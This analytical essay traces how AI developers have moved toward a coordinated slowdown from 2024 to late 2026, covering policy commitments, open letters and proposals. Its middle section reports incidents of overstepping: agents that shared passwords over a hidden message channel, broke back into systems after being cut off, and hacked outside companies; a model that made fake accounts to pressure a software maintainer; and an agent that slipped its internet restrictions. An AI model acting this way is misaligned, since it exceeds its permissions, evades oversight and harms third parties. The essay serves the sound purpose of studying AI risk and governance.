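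This was a written rule for not training an even smarter version, a step Schulman had said "maybe" about. Critics mostly objected to where OpenAI had set the levels. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework but found it vague in places and thought the critical thresholds were too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was enthusiastic at first but added a day later that a system could quite plausibly kill everyone without scoring critical in any category. The framework also applied only to OpenAI's own models. If OpenAI stopped and its competitors didn't, OpenAI would be the lab that gets 1 in the table.

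OpenAI therefore had part of a plan. These documents explained when it would stop on its own, what research it was counting on, and what sort of inspector it hoped for. They didn't cover what would happen if three companies reached AGI in the same month. OpenAI had not published a procedure for calling a joint pause, an agreement with another developer to join one, or a test for ending it.

### Whether an ordinary task could lead to power-seeking

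Schulman was also criticized for his view of what could go wrong inside a model. He told Patel that developers should make sure nothing in the training gave a model a reason to turn against them, and added, "That doesn't seem like the hardest thing to do." He said training with RLHF "does feel very safe" because the model is only trying to write a message that a person will approve of and isn't concerned about anything else in the world.

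Schulman was less sure about long tasks involving tools. He thought a model could have reason to do "wacky things" that no person would understand on the way to its result, but he doubted that this would extend to seizing power. The argument that it would, known as instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek power, resources or their own survival, since these help with almost anything. Schulman found it hard to imagine why a model would want to take over the world before coding a simple web app, but he allowed that an instruction such as "make money" might lead to "nefarious behavior".

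Zvi called this answer worrisome. He thought Schulman was too quick to dismiss the danger that an AI given a limited task would do things well outside what anyone intended. He credited Schulman with understanding the basic idea and admitting the problem with "make money", since people are likely to give AI that kind of instruction. Zvi also doubted that current methods would keep working on much more capable systems. He had told Labenz that relying only on post-training to make an AGI safe was "a pipe dream", and that Leike himself had publicly explained why RLHF wouldn't solve the problem.

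Events in 2026 allow a partial check. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark (2026), a cofounder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, summarised OpenAI's account of one incident. He writes that OpenAI's agents found a place in the company's systems where they could leave each other messages, and used it to share passwords and techniques. OpenAI cut off their access and fixed the flaw, but the agents later broke into its infrastructure again. They also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Clark's reading, the agents kept doing whatever made them better at completing their task and never decided to betray anyone.

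In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a comparable case from a cybersecurity test that July. A model attacked a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

An agent oversteps when it uses forbidden means to finish its task. It seeks power when it gathers access or control beyond what the task needs, or tries to keep them afterwards. Both incidents look like overstepping. Zvi was right on that point, and ensuring that training gives models no reason to work against their developers now looks much harder than Schulman suggested. But Schulman's remark about wacky behaviour in long tasks was a fairly good prediction.

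Instrumental convergence is about seeking power as a means to other goals, so it can apply here even though neither incident shows an AI trying to take over anything for its own sake. Stolen passwords and a private message channel are useful for many tasks, and an agent that succeeds by collecting them may learn to collect them whenever it can. Clark quotes Zvi's worry that this had already happened, since the agents had spent months in training with access to the message board. If so, agents could gradually move from overstepping to seeking power without any one task requiring them to take over the world.

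Schulman had hoped that developers would slow down if things "started to look a little bit scary". Zvi concluded from the public account that OpenAI had kept training the same model after the break-ins, without going back to an earlier version. Clark, who had no inside knowledge, urged the company to disclose what it had done.

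## Have AI developers coordinated a slowdown since?

Schulman had left OpenAI before its agents broke into those systems. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024, less than three months after taking over alignment research at OpenAI. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment at OpenAI. In February 2025 he joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, where he is chief scientist. He said little about why he left Anthropic, except that he found the new opportunity compelling.

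In July 2026 Thinking Machines set out its philosophy in an essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which objects that a handful of companies train most AI and then freeze it. Much useful knowledge is local and hard to write down, such as a shopkeeper's sense of how to arrange the shelves, so the lab wants organisations to own their models and keep adjusting the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The essay also argues that if a few companies decide what values AI acts on, anyone who captures those companies gains a great deal of power, so the lab would prefer many AIs with different owners and characters. The lab admits that people who can reshape a model deeply can also reshape it for harm.

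The essay doesn't discuss a slowdown, but it is in some tension with the one Schulman described in 2024. He thought an agreement was possible because so few organisations could train the largest models, and his company now wants far more people to train their own models.

### Written commitments in 2024 and 2025

On 21 May 2024, six days after the podcast came out, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

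That is a written promise to stop from most of the companies Schulman's coordinated slowdown would have needed. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and one company's decision to stop did not bind the others.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

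The clause could work as a deterrent. In the two-lab table above, a lab that races while the other pauses gets 4, but if the other lab responds by racing too, the first gets only 2, less than the 3 it would have got by continuing to pause. A rival that expects OpenAI to respond in kind therefore has less to gain from cutting corners.

This works only on rivals who care how OpenAI responds. A developer that gives its model away may not care, and under the clause, a release by the least careful company could then lead a more careful one to weaken its safeguards. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this. Once one poorly protected model is available to everyone, each further one adds less danger than the last, so each company could honestly conclude that its own contribution was small. If several companies had such a clause, they could all end up with weaker safeguards than any of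 them would have chosen alone.

### From an open letter to shared ceilings

Until the summer of 2026, the main question was whether companies would keep such promises. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and another at the company Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

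A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the signature list from that evening has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August.

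John Schulman is the first signatory listed. In his comment, he wrote that the letter helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" and that he would like to see labs start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In 2024 he had no answer for how an agreement would work. He still didn't offer a design, but he now wanted the companies to produce one in advance. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in the week of the podcast, also signed.

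OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi thought the wording was close to the strongest that so many people would sign. He quoted Andrew Trask's estimate that the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Zvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

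A coordinated slowdown also faced a legal difficulty that Schulman hadn't raised in 2024. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. When Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down and that he hoped its rivals would too, Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges.

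Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the same problem in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so they could verify what was happening inside. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

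Amodei also answered the question Patel had kept asking Schulman about what the companies would be waiting for. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then weren't capable of the behaviour researchers needed to study. In his view, current models are, so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. His argument doesn't include a way to tell whether the research had succeeded.

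Altman supported the call. He said slowing down would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Bloomberg, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also backed the call.

The companies signed a much weaker agreement that month. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators would do some of the checking, and each company's board would provide independent oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders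 Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal obligations. Its controls concern supervision rather than the speed of development. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The labs still had to agree on what to limit. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to get every leading developer to accept one.

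OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own proposal on 22 November. Under it, developers would promise not to exceed shared ceilings on capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. According to 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, he did not specify an initial ceiling or a starting date.

Pachocki suggested basing the ceilings partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each token that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

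Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it cheaply and early. But Pachocki conceded that it is hard to compare between labs and doesn't fully capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness seems serious to me because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. A lab could stay within the limit and keep making its models better at long tasks.

### Anthropic's six weeks

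On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for a law. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block dangerous training. The most specific is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. He called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

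Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also experiment with a 14-day waiting period, and it paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

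The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran these measures through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
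| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

The six-week delay causes an overall delay of only a few days because Anthropic postponed one training run while its other research continued. A waiting period recurs with each new AI model, so its effects accumulate. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and he stresses that the waiting-period figures are very uncertain. Those figures also assume that the waits apply throughout the coming acceleration, which a single company's experiment wouldn't guarantee.

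Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that slows down alone may lose six weeks of its lead while delaying dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the slowdown could still be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on the same date.

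OpenAI disclosed a pause of its own within hours. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September, and that this had put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an agent exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and exposed users' images. Altman and Brockman also proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grows, but they didn't explain how anyone would enforce it.

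### Objections from both directions

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would keep out competitors. Some of the plan could have that effect, since a company with Anthropic's income can afford testing and evaluators more easily than a start-up can. The charge doesn't fit the waiting period well, because the waiting period would apply to models much stronger than the existing ones, which are likely to come from the leading companies.

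Other critics think it is too early to slow down, and some of them signed the July letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in a comment preserved by akrolsmir that he didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "potentially extreme" and said it might never be necessary, but argued that nobody could safely invent a way to do it in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. The 1,324 signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want to be able to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they want to do it now.

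Lifland wants to go much further than Amodei. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi agreed with parts of the legislative plan but objected to Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to raise safety standards. He argued that this encourages competitors to copy the racing as well as the standards, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

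### What exists of the 2024 proposal

By early December 2026, companies had tried most of the individual measures that Schulman listed. They had done so separately.

| Schulman's suggestion in 2024 | Closest equivalent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Don't train the next, smarter model yet | Anthropic's delay until January; OpenAI's pauses in July and September | Each company's own choice |
| Don't deploy at scale | Anthropic's pause on general releases | One company's choice |
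| Avoid riskier kinds of training | Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Proposed for 60 to 90 days; Anthropic is trying 14 |
| Agree on limits with everyone | Pachocki's shared ceilings | Proposed, with no level or date |
| Test and monitor in layers | Audits and evaluators under the White House accord | Agreed by six companies, not legally binding |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one.

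The condition for ending a pause is hardly clearer than Schulman's was in 2024. Anthropic has given a month for its training run and described a higher standard of alignment and security, but an outsider could check the month much more easily than the standard. Pachocki wants a concrete milestone but hasn't said what it should be. The waiting period has the clearest end because it expires after a set number of days, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model, though an agency could extend it.

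### Are there still only a few developers?

Thinking Machines is a test of Schulman's premise that few organisations can train the largest models, because it launched publicly only in February 2025. Seventeen months later it released *Inkling* (Thinking Machines, 2026), a 975-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch, with freely downloadable weights.

Inkling uses only 41 billion of those parameters per token, and it trained on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. That gives 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, before any reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4 is roughly twice as high. Inkling is therefore large by parameter count but not by the computation used to train it, and it isn't evidence that a start-up can match the biggest training runs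 of 2026. Thinking Machines says Inkling isn't the strongest model available.

Inkling shows that a new company can get fairly close to the leading models without the biggest training run. On a leaderboard where people compare web apps built by different models, it scored 1257 in July, against 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1329 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, scored 1275. If these ratings work like Elo, people would prefer Fable 5's app to GLM's only about 58% of the time. Building web apps is a narrow test, and the gap may well be larger on harder work.

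Amodei's broader estimate is that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the lead would be gone within a year. A six-week pause by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

Schulman's premise probably still holds for the largest models, but an agreement would have to include everyone who could catch up while the leaders waited. Open weights make this harder because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can keep training them. Inkling's release included a demonstration in which the model wrote and ran a training job to modify itself.

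Luke Drago, who works at Thinking Machines and signed the July letter, worried about the opposite danger, that a slowdown would leave too few people in control of AI. An agreement is easier to reach among fewer developers, but it also leaves those developers with more power. Drago thought people could design a mechanism that avoided this, and wanted them to start before a crisis forced them to accept a bad one.

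An agreement that includes China would have to involve governments. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but the list does not include a cap on training.
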